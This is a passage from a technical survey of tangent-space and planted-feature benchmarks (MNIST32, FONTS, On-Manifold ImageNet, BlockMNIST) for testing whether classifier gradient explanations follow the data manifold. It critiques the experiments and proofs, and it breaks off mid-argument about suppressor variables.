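Bordt and colleagues varied only the ambient dimension by adding a decoder layer that enlarges each image to 256×256 pixels by bilinear interpolation. The resulting dataset, MNIST256, has an ambient dimension of 65,536 and a random baseline of 0.012. The tangent fraction fell for every explanation method, and SmoothGrad now improved on the plain gradient. Bordt and colleagues conjecture that alignment becomes harder as $\sqrt{k/d}$ falls, with everything else held fixed.

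This experiment also used ResNet18, a much deeper network, in place of the small classifier, so the architecture may account for part of the difference, including the change in SmoothGrad's rank.

A gradient with a lower fraction can also be better aligned with the tangent directions. A fraction of 0.1 equals the chance baseline on MNIST32 but is eight times the baseline on MNIST256, where each tangent dimension then holds about 66 times as much squared length as a normal one. By that measure, a gradient with a fraction of 0.1 on MNIST256 would be much better aligned than the standard gradient on MNIST32, which has a fraction of 0.31.

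Enlarging the images also adds directions in which the data never vary. Interpolation is linear, so the enlarged images lie in a subspace of at most 1,024 dimensions, which leaves at least 64,512 such directions. A classifier may keep random sensitivity to them from its starting weights, which would lower the tangent fraction even if the classifier responded to every enlarged digit exactly as a smaller network responds to the original.

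### Removing pixels and retraining

The remove-and-retrain test, or ROAR, checks whether an explanation ranks the important pixels first. Researchers delete the highest-ranked pixels from every image, train a new classifier on the damaged images and measure how far accuracy drops. A larger drop means the deleted pixels carried more information about the label.

Bordt and colleagues ran this test on MNIST32 and found that Input × Gradient gave the best ranking of the four explanation methods. They then tried a ranking that ignores the classifier and scores each pixel by the tangent fraction of a vector that changes only that pixel. This fraction equals $\sqrt{P_{ii}}$ and is high for pixels that vary a lot along the surface near the given image. At the point on the three-pixel wire where the tangent is $(1,1,0)$, the first two pixels score 0.71 and the third scores 0.

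This ranking beat all four explanations. Bordt and colleagues see this as a reason Input × Gradient succeeds, since the method with the highest tangent fraction also came closest to the best ranking.

The success of the tangent-space ranking also shows a limit of the test. The ranking would be the same for a trained classifier, an untrained one or no classifier at all, so its success cannot mean that it explains a classifier's decision. It succeeds because an MNIST32 image contains only a digit, so the pixels that vary along the surface are the ones that form the digit and determine the label. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking would fail on images with an extra object irrelevant to the class, because moving or changing that object is also a tangent direction.

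The same objection applies to the tangent fraction on this dataset. Readable gradients might follow the data manifold, or they might follow the part of the image that carries the label. MNIST32 hardly separates these two hypotheses, because the manifold and the label-carrying part of the image nearly coincide.

### The user study

Bordt and colleagues also asked 30 students, most with no experience of machine learning, to judge the pictures. Each student made 50 choices between two pictures, with the option of calling them similar. Nobody told the students about gradients or manifolds.

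| Task | Picture A (mean tangent fraction) | Picture B (mean tangent fraction) | Chose A | Chose B | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1: which is more structured? | Normal part of an explanation (0) | Tangent part (1) | 0 | 580 | 20 |
| MNIST 2: which is more structured? | Explanation with the lower fraction (0.32) | Explanation of the same image with the higher fraction (0.38) | 143 | 315 | 142 |
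| CIFAR 1: which better highlights the object? | Gradient (0.27) | Input × Gradient (0.43) | 36 | 217 | 47 |

Bordt and colleagues report $p < 0.01$ for each task and call the study strong evidence for their hypothesis, but the three tasks support different parts of the hypothesis to different degrees.

None of the 600 choices in MNIST 1 favoured the normal part. This shows that tangent vectors of this decoder look structured, but a random tangent vector would probably have done well too.

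MNIST 2 tests the hypothesis more directly, because it compares whole explanations that differ only slightly in tangent fraction. Students who expressed a preference chose the explanation with the higher fraction 69% of the time, but those choices were only a little over half of the total. The two pictures could also come from different methods, which differ in more than their tangent fractions. Input × Gradient, for example, leaves the background blank, which alone may make a picture look more structured. A cleaner experiment would show the same gradient with its normal component scaled down by different amounts.

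The students were not asked in either MNIST task whether the picture explained the classification. The instructions illustrated "structured" with a letter A, as opposed to randomly placed red and blue dots. The workshop version nevertheless describes the students' choices as judgements of perceptual alignment.

The CIFAR task came closer to that question because it was about the object in a colour photograph. However, its manifold was only an autoencoder's estimate. The task also compared the plain gradient with Input × Gradient, which copies some of the photograph's light and dark areas into the picture it produces, and students may have recognised those areas. The 300 choices came from a pool of 15 cases, each appearing about 20 times, so the result is weaker evidence about new photographs than 300 choices on different cases would be.

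### What "exact" covers

The tangent space of an MNIST32 image is exact for the surface the decoder defines, so estimation error cannot explain the fraction of 0.31.

The dimension is slightly less certain. Training a variational autoencoder penalises information in the code, so some of the ten code numbers may end up with little or no effect on the decoded image. Each of these would still count as a tangent direction, like the nearly invisible third pixel in the earlier example.

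MNIST32 has exact tangent spaces, but its labels can be wrong. A neural network assigned them, and its labels differed from the original MNIST labels on 4% of the test digits. An accuracy above 99% means that a classifier's predictions match the network's labels. These are easier to match than the original labels because they are a fixed function of the generated image, whereas an autoencoder can erase the stroke that made a person label a digit "4" instead of "9". Wrong labels don't affect the tangent spaces, but they can make a gradient look like a poor explanation when it correctly shows how the classifier reproduces an odd label.

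Filtering changes how the data are distributed on the surface but leaves the surface itself unchanged. Before filtering, the codes follow the normal density $\varphi(z)$. Afterwards, their density is proportional to $\varphi(z)\,p(z)^2$, where $p(z)$ is the labelling network's confidence in the decoded image. Ambiguous digits become rarer, which makes the classes easier to separate but gives the classifier less information about where the boundary between them should be. Classes that the labelling network labels with less confidence also become rarer, so the ten classes need not be equally common.

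The largest gap is between the decoder's surface and real handwriting. A ten-number code can't reproduce every irregularity of a pen stroke, and the decoder smooths out sharp detail. Its surface therefore probably bends less sharply than the curve that Simard and colleagues traced by sliding an image of a 3.

In *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, Koulakis and Seibold (2026) measured how well a related autoencoder, the β-VAE, recovers a surface that is known in advance. They used dSprites, a set of 64×64 images of a square, an ellipse or a heart. Each shape varies in size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position, so its images lie on a four-dimensional surface. They trained the autoencoder, which encodes each image as ten numbers, on between 1% and 100% of the available images and recorded its largest error on 500 held-out images.

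The error fell roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$ or more slowly, where $n$ is the number of training images. At $n^{-1/4}$, halving the error takes sixteen times as much data. Koulakis and Seibold add that a single power law described the β-VAE's error less well than it described the error of a simpler method, which fits flat patches to neighbouring images. They tested a standard configuration, and a better-tuned autoencoder might do better.

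Even a small distance between two surfaces does not guarantee similar tangent spaces. The curve

$$\big(z,\ 0.01\sin(100z)\big)$$

never strays more than 0.01 from the horizontal axis, but at $z = 0$ its tangent is $(1, 1)$, at 45 degrees to the axis. An autoencoder that replaced the curve with the axis would reconstruct every point almost perfectly and get the tangent direction badly wrong. For a classifier trained on the decoder's own images this does no harm, because the smooth surface really is where those images lie. It becomes a problem when someone assumes that real digits have the same tangent directions.

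Image sets with explicit transformations avoid the decoder altogether. Koulakis and Seibold sample such images on a dense grid and estimate each tangent vector from two neighbours,

$$\frac{u(\theta + h) - u(\theta - h)}{2h},$$

where $u(\theta)$ is the image at setting $\theta$ of one property and $h$ is the grid spacing. For a smooth surface the error shrinks in proportion to $h^2$. Very fine grids can cause trouble, since moving a shape by a tiny part of a pixel produces artefacts unless the resolution is high enough.

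Their framework also allows experiments with classifiers, but the direction a gradient should point would depend on the choice of label. The squares, ellipses and hearts form three separate surfaces, so a classifier that tells the shapes apart could correctly have a gradient normal to all three. Labelling one shape by its position or orientation would put the classes on the same surface, as in MNIST32.

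### Later use of the method

Simpson, Costanza and colleagues (2025), in *Tangentially Aligned Integrated Gradients for User-Friendly Explanations*, reused the implementation and the ten-dimensional setting, but approximated the tangent space with a convolutional autoencoder. They optimised the tangent fraction instead of only measuring it. For each image, they searched for the reference image that makes the Integrated Gradients explanation as tangent as possible, by minimising the squared length of the explanation's normal part.

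They measure $t^2$, the fraction of the squared length that lies in the tangent space. For one MNIST example, it was 0.94 with the optimised reference image and between 0.11 and 0.24 with four common choices, such as an all-black image or random noise. They describe the explanations from the optimised reference images as clear and those from most common choices as random noise.

The baseline in the paper's plots is too high because the plots show $t^2$ against $\sqrt{k/d}$, which is the baseline for $t$. The correct baseline for $t^2$ is $k/d$, which for MNIST32 is 0.0098 instead of 0.099. The common choices in the MNIST example have tangent fractions $t$ from 0.33 to 0.49, so their $t^2$ values are between 11 and 25 times the correct baseline. An explanation below the line in the plots may still be better aligned than chance.

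Optimising the measure has a more basic problem. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the explanation at pixel $i$ is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, where $x'$ is the reference image. If no weight is zero and any reference image is allowed, we can produce almost any small explanation. For example, the three-pixel classifier has weights $(2, -1, 0.5)$, and the tangent at the image $(0.5, 0.25, 0.25)$ is $(1, 1, 0)$. The reference image $(0.45, 0.35, 0.25)$ gives the explanation $(0.1, 0.1, 0)$, and $(0.55, 0.15, 0.25)$ gives $(-0.1, -0.1, 0)$. Both explanations have a tangent fraction of 1, but they have opposite signs at the first two pixels.

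Simpson and colleagues' theory requires the reference image to lie on the data manifold, which would exclude both of these and leave much less freedom. But with that restriction, a perfectly tangent explanation may not exist.

*Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* instead uses a variational autoencoder to build the path from the reference image to the input image in code space, so that the intermediate images stay closer to the data. This changes where the method evaluates the gradient but does not by itself force the explanation into the tangent space.

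## Rendered letters and images from a fixed GAN

MNIST32 depends on two neural networks, a decoder that generates the digits and a classifier that labels them. A program can render printed letters without either network, because it starts from a known letter and font. Stutz and colleagues built such a dataset, FONTS, in 2018, with images even simpler than handwritten digits. In 2020 another group aimed for realism instead and replaced photographs with near copies from a GAN.

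### Rendering letters

FONTS contains the letters A to J in 1,000 Google fonts. For each letter in each font, Stutz and colleagues drew 112 random transformations, with each value spread evenly over its range:

| Transformation | Numbers needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Shear | 2 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Scale | 1 | 0.75 to 1.15 |
| Rotation | 1 | −90° to 90° |

This gives 1.12 million images of 28×28 pixels, 960,000 for training and 160,000 for testing. A spatial transformer applies the transformations. For each pixel of the new image, it finds the matching position in the original letter and interpolates the brightness there. We can differentiate the new image with respect to all six numbers, which gives the tangent directions without a learned decoder. With $k = 6$ and $d = 784$, the random baseline is $\sqrt{6/784} \approx 0.087$.

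The six directions are not always independent. Rotating a letter by a small angle $a$ moves the point $(u, v)$ to about $(u - av,\ v + au)$. One shear adds a multiple of $v$ to $u$, and the other adds a multiple of $u$ to $v$, so two small shears of opposite sign have the same effect as the rotation. The tangent space at an upright, unsheared letter therefore has at most five dimensions. Near such a letter, one singular value of the Jacobian is nearly zero, which causes the same problem as unused code numbers in a decoder.

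Font and letter are discrete choices, and changing the six numbers cannot turn an A into a B or a light font into a bold one. The images therefore lie on 10,000 separate surfaces, one for each letter in each font. The main experiments used 250 to 40,000 training images, so even the largest training set had only about four images per surface.

As with the concentric spheres, moving along one of these surfaces never changes the class. Erasing the bottom bar of an E turns it into an F. This change is mostly normal to the E's surface, and a good classifier should respond to it. Thickening a stroke is also mostly normal to the surface, although a person would see it as ordinary variation between fonts. A low tangent fraction on FONTS would therefore not indicate a bad gradient.

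### Projecting adversarial examples back

Stutz and colleagues attacked their 2018 classifiers by changing each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each adversarial example $\tilde x$, they searched for the closest image on the original letter's surface. They kept the font and letter fixed and adjusted the six transformation parameters in 100 gradient steps to reduce the pixel distance. The search almost always ended at the original image $x$ or very close to it.

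To see why this suggests a nearly perpendicular departure, write the perturbation as $\delta = \tilde x - x$. If the surface is almost flat over this distance, the closest point to $\tilde x$ is $x + P\delta$, where $P$ projects onto the tangent space. When the closest point is $x$ itself, $P\delta$ must be zero, so $\delta$ has no tangent part. The distance from the adversarial example to the surface is

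$$\lVert \delta - P\delta \rVert = \lVert\delta\rVert\sqrt{1 - t^2},$$

where $t$ is now the tangent fraction of the perturbation. Stutz and colleagues found that this distance was about equal to $\lVert\delta\rVert$, which again requires a small $t$.

The distance changes little with $t$, though. It is 99.6% of the perturbation's length at $t = 0.087$ and still 95% at $t = 0.31$, which is the mean fraction for a standard classifier's gradients on MNIST32. The position of the closest image is more informative. For a perturbation of length 4, the closest image would be about 0.35 from the original at $t = 0.087$ and 1.24 at $t = 0.31$.

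Random noise would also pass this test, since a random perturbation typically makes an angle of about 85° with a six-dimensional tangent space in 784 dimensions. The FONTS result is good evidence that adversarial examples leave the surface, but without a comparison with random vectors it doesn't show that they avoid tangent directions.

### From the perturbation to the gradient

The perturbation can also point in a very different direction from the gradient. The attack starts from a random change, takes up to 40 steps with Adam and caps the change to each pixel separately. Shamir and colleagues note that attacks with a per-pixel limit can enlarge tiny derivatives in the background until they match the large ones on the object. Suppose only the first pixel of a 100-pixel image is a tangent direction. A gradient of 1 at that pixel and 0.01 at the other 99 has a tangent fraction of 0.995. A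 one-step attack that uses only the gradient's signs changes all 100 pixels by the same amount, so its perturbation has a tangent fraction of 0.1.

Stutz and colleagues repeated the projection with an attack that penalises the perturbation's overall length instead of limiting the change to each pixel, and those adversarial examples were also off the surface. The per-pixel limit therefore probably does not explain the whole result, but the comparison with chance is still missing.

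Stutz and colleagues also argue that if a well-trained classifier's loss is constant along the surface, its derivative in every tangent direction is zero, so any remaining loss gradient must be normal to the surface. This is correct if the loss is exactly constant, but they apply it to a loss that is only close to zero everywhere on the surface, and the argument can fail in that case.

With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss gradient is

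$$\nabla L = -(1-p)\,\nabla(S_y - S_{\text{other}}),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct class and $S_y$ its score. As the classifier becomes more confident, $1-p$ shrinks the tangent and normal parts by the same factor and leaves the direction alone. For example, suppose that all images lie on the $x_1$ axis, with one class between 0.5 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.5, and that the scores differ by $20x_1$. The loss is below 0.00005 at every image, yet its gradient lies entirely along the axis, with a tangent fraction of 1.

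### Attacks and training on the surface

An on-manifold adversarial example is an image on the surface that a classifier mislabels even though its true class has not changed. To find one on FONTS, Stutz and colleagues searched for the small change to the six transformation numbers that most increased the loss. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to those numbers is $J^\top \nabla L$, where $J$ is the renderer's Jacobian. Multiplying by $J^\top$ sends every normal vector to zero, so the search uses only the tangent part of the loss gradient.

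The search found such examples in 2018, though they were much harder to find than ordinary ones. Those it found looked like the original letter at a slightly different angle, size or slant. At least some of the classifiers' gradients therefore had a non-negligible tangent component.

Larger training sets lowered the success rate of these attacks along with the test error. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness on the surface is essentially the same thing as generalisation. Ordinary attacks succeeded about as often however many images the network had trained on. The proofs for linear subspaces lead one to expect this, because extra images from the same surface reveal little about normal directions. (The FONTS networks are convolutional and the surfaces are curved, so the proofs don't strictly apply.)

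Training on on-manifold adversarial examples substantially reduced test error, especially when there were few training images, but did not change robustness to ordinary attacks. Choosing the transformations at random instead was not effective. Ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy, and a network trained that way needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match a standard one.

The benefit depends on a good description of the surface. When Stutz and colleagues replaced the renderer with a learned generator for each class, the gain remained on FONTS and on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, but shrank on pictures of clothing. With one generator for all classes, test error rose slightly because some of the changes turned an image into a real member of another class.

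These results suggest that a higher tangent fraction is not always better. Training with on-manifold examples makes a classifier less sensitive to small movements along each letter's manifold, which should shrink the tangent part of its gradient. This training doesn't improve ordinary robustness, so it probably leaves most of the normal part unchanged. The tangent fraction should therefore fall while the classifier becomes more accurate.

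### Replacing photographs with generated copies

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, wanted images with the textures and variety of photographs. They built their dataset, On-Manifold ImageNet, from photographs in ten broad groups of ImageNet categories, with 69,480 for training and 7,200 for testing. They trained the image generator StyleGAN on photographs from these groups. For each photograph, they then searched for the code whose generated image came closest to it, and put that generated image in the dataset. They measured closeness by pixel differences plus a learned measure of perceptual similarity.

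StyleGAN converts a random 512-number code into a 512-number style vector, which it feeds to every layer of the generator. *Image2StyleGAN* (2019) found that one style vector was not enough to reproduce a given photograph, and used a separate vector for each layer. Lin and colleagues also used separate vectors in the published version of their paper, although an earlier version describes a single vector.

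This choice has a large effect on the baseline. The images have 256×256 pixels in three colours, so $d = 196{,}608$. The layer list in *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020), for the next version of StyleGAN, has two style inputs at each resolution. From 4×4 up to 256×256 there are seven resolutions, which makes 14 vectors and $14 \times 512 = 7{,}168$ numbers. That gives a random baseline of

$$\sqrt{7168/196608} \approx 0.19,$$

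compared with 0.05 for a single style vector. The true value may be somewhat below 0.19, since some of the 7,168 numbers may have no separate effect on the image. StyleGAN also has random noise inputs, which would add more dimensions unless one holds them fixed.

Separate vectors also weaken the claim that the surface represents real images. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) warns that they can reproduce arbitrary images that should have no code. The surface is known exactly, but it includes images that the generator would never produce from a random code. One NeurIPS review (2020) of the paper similarly objects that an exactly defined surface may not be meaningful.

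### Robustness on On-Manifold ImageNet

In 2020 Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks in several ways. Pixel attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. Code attacks could change each number in the code by up to 0.02, so the attacked image stayed on the surface. The table gives the accuracy of four networks, and the last column shows their accuracy on the original test photographs.

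| Training | Generated images | Under pixel attack | Under code attack | Original photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% | 67.21% |
| On pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% | 71.08% |
| On code attacks | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% | 73.88% |
| On both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% | 74.72% |

Each kind of training helped mainly against the kind of attack it used. Training on code attacks also raised accuracy on unaltered images, as on-manifold training had on FONTS. A weaker version with one-step attacks raised it further, to 80.77%. Lin and colleagues used one generator for all ten classes, which had failed for Stutz and colleagues, but their code changes were evidently small enough to leave most labels correct.

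Training on both kinds of attack also helped against some attacks not used in training. Accuracy under simulated fog rose from 19.76% with pixel training alone to 31.78%. On the original photographs, it rose from 23.28% to 36.25%, but accuracy under Gabor noise, also not used in training, fell slightly. One NeurIPS reviewer asked whether these gains came from the surface or simply from a greater variety of attacks during training, which the experiments don't settle. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review expressed doubt that the defence worked but described the dataset as a promising way to test ideas about manifolds.

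Nobody seems to have replicated the results independently. The ImageNet figures in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) are almost identical to those of Lin and colleagues, down to the second decimal place, so they are probably the same measurements.

### What the attacks imply about gradients

Neither Stutz and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues report tangent fractions, and no later study appears to have published any for either dataset. The closest measurement is the distance from adversarial examples to the surface on FONTS. All other claims about gradient directions on these datasets are inferred from how often attacks succeed.

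For On-Manifold ImageNet, pixel training raised accuracy under pixel attack by 39 percentage points but accuracy under code attack by only 7. It may have shrunk the normal part of the gradient much more than the tangent part, which would raise the tangent fraction, as adversarial training did on MNIST32. Code training had the reverse pattern, so it should lower the fraction, even though it gave higher accuracy on unaltered images.

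This reading may be wrong for several reasons. An attack's success depends on how far the image is from the decision boundary as well as on the slope of the score. The two attack limits are also in different units, so a change of 0.02 in every code number might move the image much further than a change of 4/255 in every pixel. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* acknowledges that images from code attacks are often not close to the originals. Another NeurIPS reviewer suggested that code attacks might exploit odd behaviour of the generator instead of a weakness in the classifier.

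The standard network lost 7.5 percentage points when it moved from generated images to the original photographs, while the pixel-trained network lost 2.2. A photograph differs from its generated copy in ways that the generator could not reproduce well, so much of the difference probably lies off the surface. The pixel-trained network's smaller drop is consistent with a weaker response to normal directions, although the differences between photographs and their copies are far larger than the small steps that a gradient describes.

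### Renderer, decoder or projected photographs

| | FONTS | MNIST32 | On-Manifold ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the images | Renderer | Random codes passed through a decoder | GAN copies of photographs |
| Realism | Distorted printed letters | Smooth handwritten digits | Varied colour scenes, with some fine detail lost |
| Source of the labels | Letter chosen for rendering | Neural network | Category of the original photograph |
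| Classes share a surface | No | Yes | Yes |
| $k$ | 6 | 10 | Up to 7,168 |
| $d$ | 784 | 1,024 | 196,608 |
| $k/d$ | 0.8% | 1.0% | Up to 3.6% |
| Random baseline | 0.087 | 0.099 | Up to 0.19 |

FONTS has the most reliable labels because the program records which letter it drew, though a person could not always recover the label from the image. For example, the rotation range allows an I with serifs to lie on its side, where it looks much like an H. On-Manifold ImageNet takes its labels from real photographs, but a generated copy may lack the detail that justified the label. *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* acknowledges in its supplement that projection loses some fine-grained detail. This loss is less harmful for the dataset's broad categories than it would be for breeds of dog.

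A surface shared by the classes matters more than perfect labels when testing whether gradients should follow the surface. MNIST32 and On-Manifold ImageNet are therefore better suited to this test, because a tangent movement can change the class. On-Manifold ImageNet also has backgrounds, so a gradient could lie in the tangent space and still highlight something irrelevant to the label.

*Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses* (Lau, Liu and colleagues, 2021) replaced the GAN with a normalizing flow, an invertible generator that has a code for every possible image, which removes the gap between photographs and generated copies. But because the map is invertible, the code must have as many numbers as the image has pixel values, so $k = d$ and the tangent fraction is always 1.

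Measuring the fraction by storing the full Jacobian also takes far more memory for On-Manifold ImageNet than for FONTS. The Jacobian has 4,704 entries for a FONTS image but about 1.4 billion for an On-Manifold ImageNet image, or 5.6 GB at 32-bit precision. We can avoid storing it by finding the code change $v$ that minimises $\lVert Jv - g\rVert$, where $g$ is the gradient. At the minimum, $Jv$ is the gradient's projection into the tangent space. Standard iterative methods for this problem need only products with $J$ and $J^\top$, which automatic differentiation can compute.

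## Datasets with planted features

A gradient can lie in the tangent space and still highlight an irrelevant object in the background. MNIST32 cannot reveal this failure because its images contain only digits. Researchers can look for it with planted-feature datasets, in which they know which part of each image determines the label. They then check whether the gradient highlights that part, rather than whether it is tangent to a manifold.

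Such a dataset needs only a mask that marks the label-carrying pixels in each image, without a decoder or a Jacobian. But a mask gives less information than a tangent space, because it shows where the gradient should be large but not what pattern it should have there. Random noise confined to the right pixels would therefore get a perfect score.

### BlockMNIST

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli built a dataset of this kind, BlockMNIST, for *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021). Their retraining test on real images, DiffROAR, had already cast doubt on the gradients of standard models. Each BlockMNIST image is 56 pixels tall and 28 pixels wide, with two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains an MNIST digit, 0 or 1, which is the label. The other, called the null block, contains a square patch of horizontal, vertical and slanted lines that is the same for both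 classes. The order of the blocks is random.

In 2021 they trained a convolutional network (ResNet18) and a fully connected network on these images, each with both standard and adversarial training. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy on test images. Blacking out the null block left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks were classifying by the digit.

The standard networks' gradients nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted almost only the digit. The same contrast appeared with 2s and 4s, with 3s and 7s, and with all ten digits.

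Shah and colleagues proposed that the gradient highlights the null block because other images have their digit there, an effect they named feature leakage. To test this, they made BlockMNIST-Top, a version in which the digit is always on top and the null block is always at the bottom. The gradients of standard networks trained on this version highlighted the digit and not the null block, so the block's own lines and edges cannot explain the original result.

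They also measured the leakage as the fraction of pixels with the largest derivatives that fell in the null block. The null block is half the image, so a random ranking would score about 0.5. The fraction was much higher for standard networks than for robust ones, and much higher on BlockMNIST than on BlockMNIST-Top.

Convolutional networks trained with the digit on top were about 55% accurate when the digit moved to the bottom, barely better than guessing, even though they apply the same filters everywhere.

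Weights left over from initialisation can also make gradients noisy, as the proofs for linear subspaces showed. Shah and colleagues compared gradients before and after training on four ordinary image datasets. They concluded that initialisation matters little, because the trained gradients were at least ten times as large as the initial ones and uncorrelated with them. This check is not conclusive, because training also changes the later layers, which could remove the correlation even if some first-layer weights never changed. BlockMNIST-Top is better evidence, since leftover weights alone would not make gradients highlight the null block only when other images have digits in that position.

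### Is leakage a mistake?

Drawing part of a 0 in the null block might well raise a network's score for "0", since the network has learned to detect digits in both places. In that case the derivative is correct. Shah and colleagues accept that the effect seems natural in hindsight, but point out that people use these pictures to find the parts of an image that led to a decision. Someone who sees the null block highlighted will probably conclude, wrongly, that it contributed to the decision.

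*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* comes close to that conclusion. In it, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) describe feature leakage as a classifier's reliance on uninformative artefacts, and they try to remove it by editing the network's weights. On BlockMNIST, their standard network had 99.17% accuracy and a leakage score of 3.597, calculated from Integrated Gradients. An edit based on one cleaned image lowered the score to 2.417 and the accuracy only to 99.03%. Fine-tuning on 20 cleaned images lowered the score only to 2.929. The edit makes the explanation cleaner, but the 2021 blackout test suggests that the network already relied little on the patch.

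In 2021, Shah and colleagues also found leakage in Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and three other explanation methods. One of the three covers part of the image and records how the score changes, without using a gradient.

BlockMNIST cannot show whether gradients should follow the data manifold or only the part that carries the label. Because the null patch never changes, every small change from one image to another occurs in the digit block. A gradient in the null block is therefore both unrelated to the label and normal to the data manifold. Shah and colleagues regard their results as consistent with the idea that adversarial training aligns a classifier with the manifold. A dataset that separated the two explanations would need a distractor that varies, such as a second digit chosen independently of the label. Small changes to that digit would be tangent to the manifold, but a gradient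 that followed only the label would have no component along them.

### Ten coordinates, five of which can carry the label

The theorem about feature leakage uses a simpler dataset, in which an image is a row of $B$ blocks. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A random block $j$ from the first half of the row carries the label, and every block contains a little noise:

$$x = (\eta g_1,\ \dots,\ y u + \eta g_j,\ \dots,\ \eta g_B).$$

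Here $u$ is a fixed vector of length 1, the $g_i$ are random vectors of length at most 1, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the noise. The second half of the row never carries the label.

Theorem 1 concerns an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network with the largest possible margin, the same kind of classifier as in the later proof by Bordt and colleagues. If $\eta < 1/(10B)$, there is such a classifier whose loss gradient has the same nonzero length in every block of the first half, regardless of which block carries the label in a given image, and is zero in the second half.

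To see why, take ten blocks of one pixel each, with no noise and $u = 1$. There are only ten possible images, five for each class. For example, the image $(0,0,1,0,0,0,0,0,0,0)$ has label $+1$, and its negative has label $-1$. If $s = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$, the classifier is, up to a constant factor,

$$f(x) = \max(s + 1,\ 0) - \max(1 - s,\ 0).$$

Every image with label $+1$ has $s = 1$ and a score of 2, and every image with label $-1$ has $s = -1$ and a score of $-2$. Since the score depends only on the sum, its gradient is a multiple of $(1,1,1,1,1,0,0,0,0,0)$ at every image. (The function has a kink at every image, but the gradient has the same direction on both sides.) Only one of the five highlighted pixels carries the label in any given image, so 80% of the gradient's squared length falls on pixels that don't carry the label in that image.

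A network could avoid this by giving each pixel its own detector, which responds only when that pixel is far from zero:

$$h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big[\max(3x_i - 1,\ 0) - \max(-3x_i - 1,\ 0)\big].$$

At the image above, only the detectors for the third pixel are active, so the gradient points along that pixel alone. But because this classifier spreads its weights over separate detectors, its margin is only about 0.03, compared with about 0.20 for a summing classifier with weights of the same total size. Training that favours a large margin therefore tends to produce the summing classifier.

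Shah and colleagues trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on these ten images. All the networks classified every image correctly. The standard networks put equal weight on all five pixels, as the theorem predicts. Networks trained against changes of up to 0.35 in every pixel highlighted only the pixel that carried the label. A linear model's gradient is the same at every image, so it necessarily spread over all five pixels too.

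The two formulas may explain why adversarial training makes a difference. An attacker who lowers all five pixels by 0.35 reduces the sum from 1 to $-0.75$, so the summing classifier gets the label wrong, as it does whenever the pixels are lowered by more than 0.2. The detectors still get the label right after the 0.35 change, because the label pixel, now at 0.65, contributes 0.95 and the other four, at $-0.35$, contribute $-0.05$ each, for a total of 0.75.

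Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads to $h$ when the permitted change is close to 0.5, but this has not been proved. They do prove that if it does, the gradient highlights only the label pixel. The conjecture cannot be exactly right, because with five pixels $h$ misclassifies images once the change exceeds 0.4. At 0.45, for instance, the label pixel contributes 0.65 and the others together contribute $-1.4$. Detectors that ignored everything below 0.45 would still classify correctly, and their gradient would also point along the label pixel alone, so the explanation may still hold with a different threshold.

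### Signal and distractor

Srinivas and colleagues gave a general definition of the part of an image that a gradient should highlight. For each image $x$, a mask $m(x)$ marks some pixels with 1 and the rest with 0, and the pixels marked 0 must be statistically independent of the label. The definition uses the mask that meets this condition with the fewest 1s on average. The pixels marked 1 are the signal, and the rest are the distractor.

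In a set of cat and dog photographs with varied backgrounds, the animal would be the signal. If most of the dogs were on grass, the grass would be part of the signal too. Some datasets have no useful decomposition. Srinivas and colleagues give the example of one that mixes ordinary photographs with pictures of deep space, where the background always carries some information about the class.

Their Theorem 2 states that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one that outputs the true probability of each class, lie on the "signal manifold", the surface formed by the signal alone. The proof starts from

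$$\nabla \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(x \mid j).$$

Each term on the right contains the gradient of a class's density, which splits into a signal part and a distractor part. The proof takes the distractor part to be the same vector $v$ for every class, because the distractor is independent of the label. The class probabilities add up to 1, so the distractor part of the whole expression is $v - v = 0$.

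They base their alternative to the manifold hypothesis on this theorem, replacing the data manifold with the signal manifold. They also expect the gradients of robust models to lie closer to the signal manifold than those of standard models. To test this in 2023, they made a variant of BlockMNIST that replaces the patch with the letter "A". Each image has an MNIST digit in one half and the "A" in the other, in random order. They trained two ResNet18 networks, one standard and one adversarially, then added noise to only the digit or only the letter and measured how much the outputs changed.

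The standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. The difference was much greater for the robust network, whose gradients looked like digits.

The standard network's result can be consistent with the BlockMNIST result, in which standard gradients highlighted both blocks. For faint noise, the mean squared change in a score is proportional to the squared length of the gradient in the noisy region, so a network can have a clearly visible gradient on the letter and still be more sensitive to the digit. Gradients can leak to different degrees, and a picture scaled to make its brightest pixels stand out can hide the difference.

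Srinivas and colleagues take the experiment as evidence that robust models are less sensitive to directions off the signal manifold. This evidence is indirect because independent noise on a digit's pixels is also mostly off that manifold. The experiment compares two regions of the image rather than tangent and normal directions within the signal. The letter also never varies, so this dataset, like BlockMNIST, cannot separate the signal manifold from the data manifold.

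### A distractor that the ideal classifier needs

Theorem 2 is not true under its stated definition. A pixel can be independent of the label and still help an ideal classifier, and statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. Take a label $y$ of $\pm1$ and two pixels,

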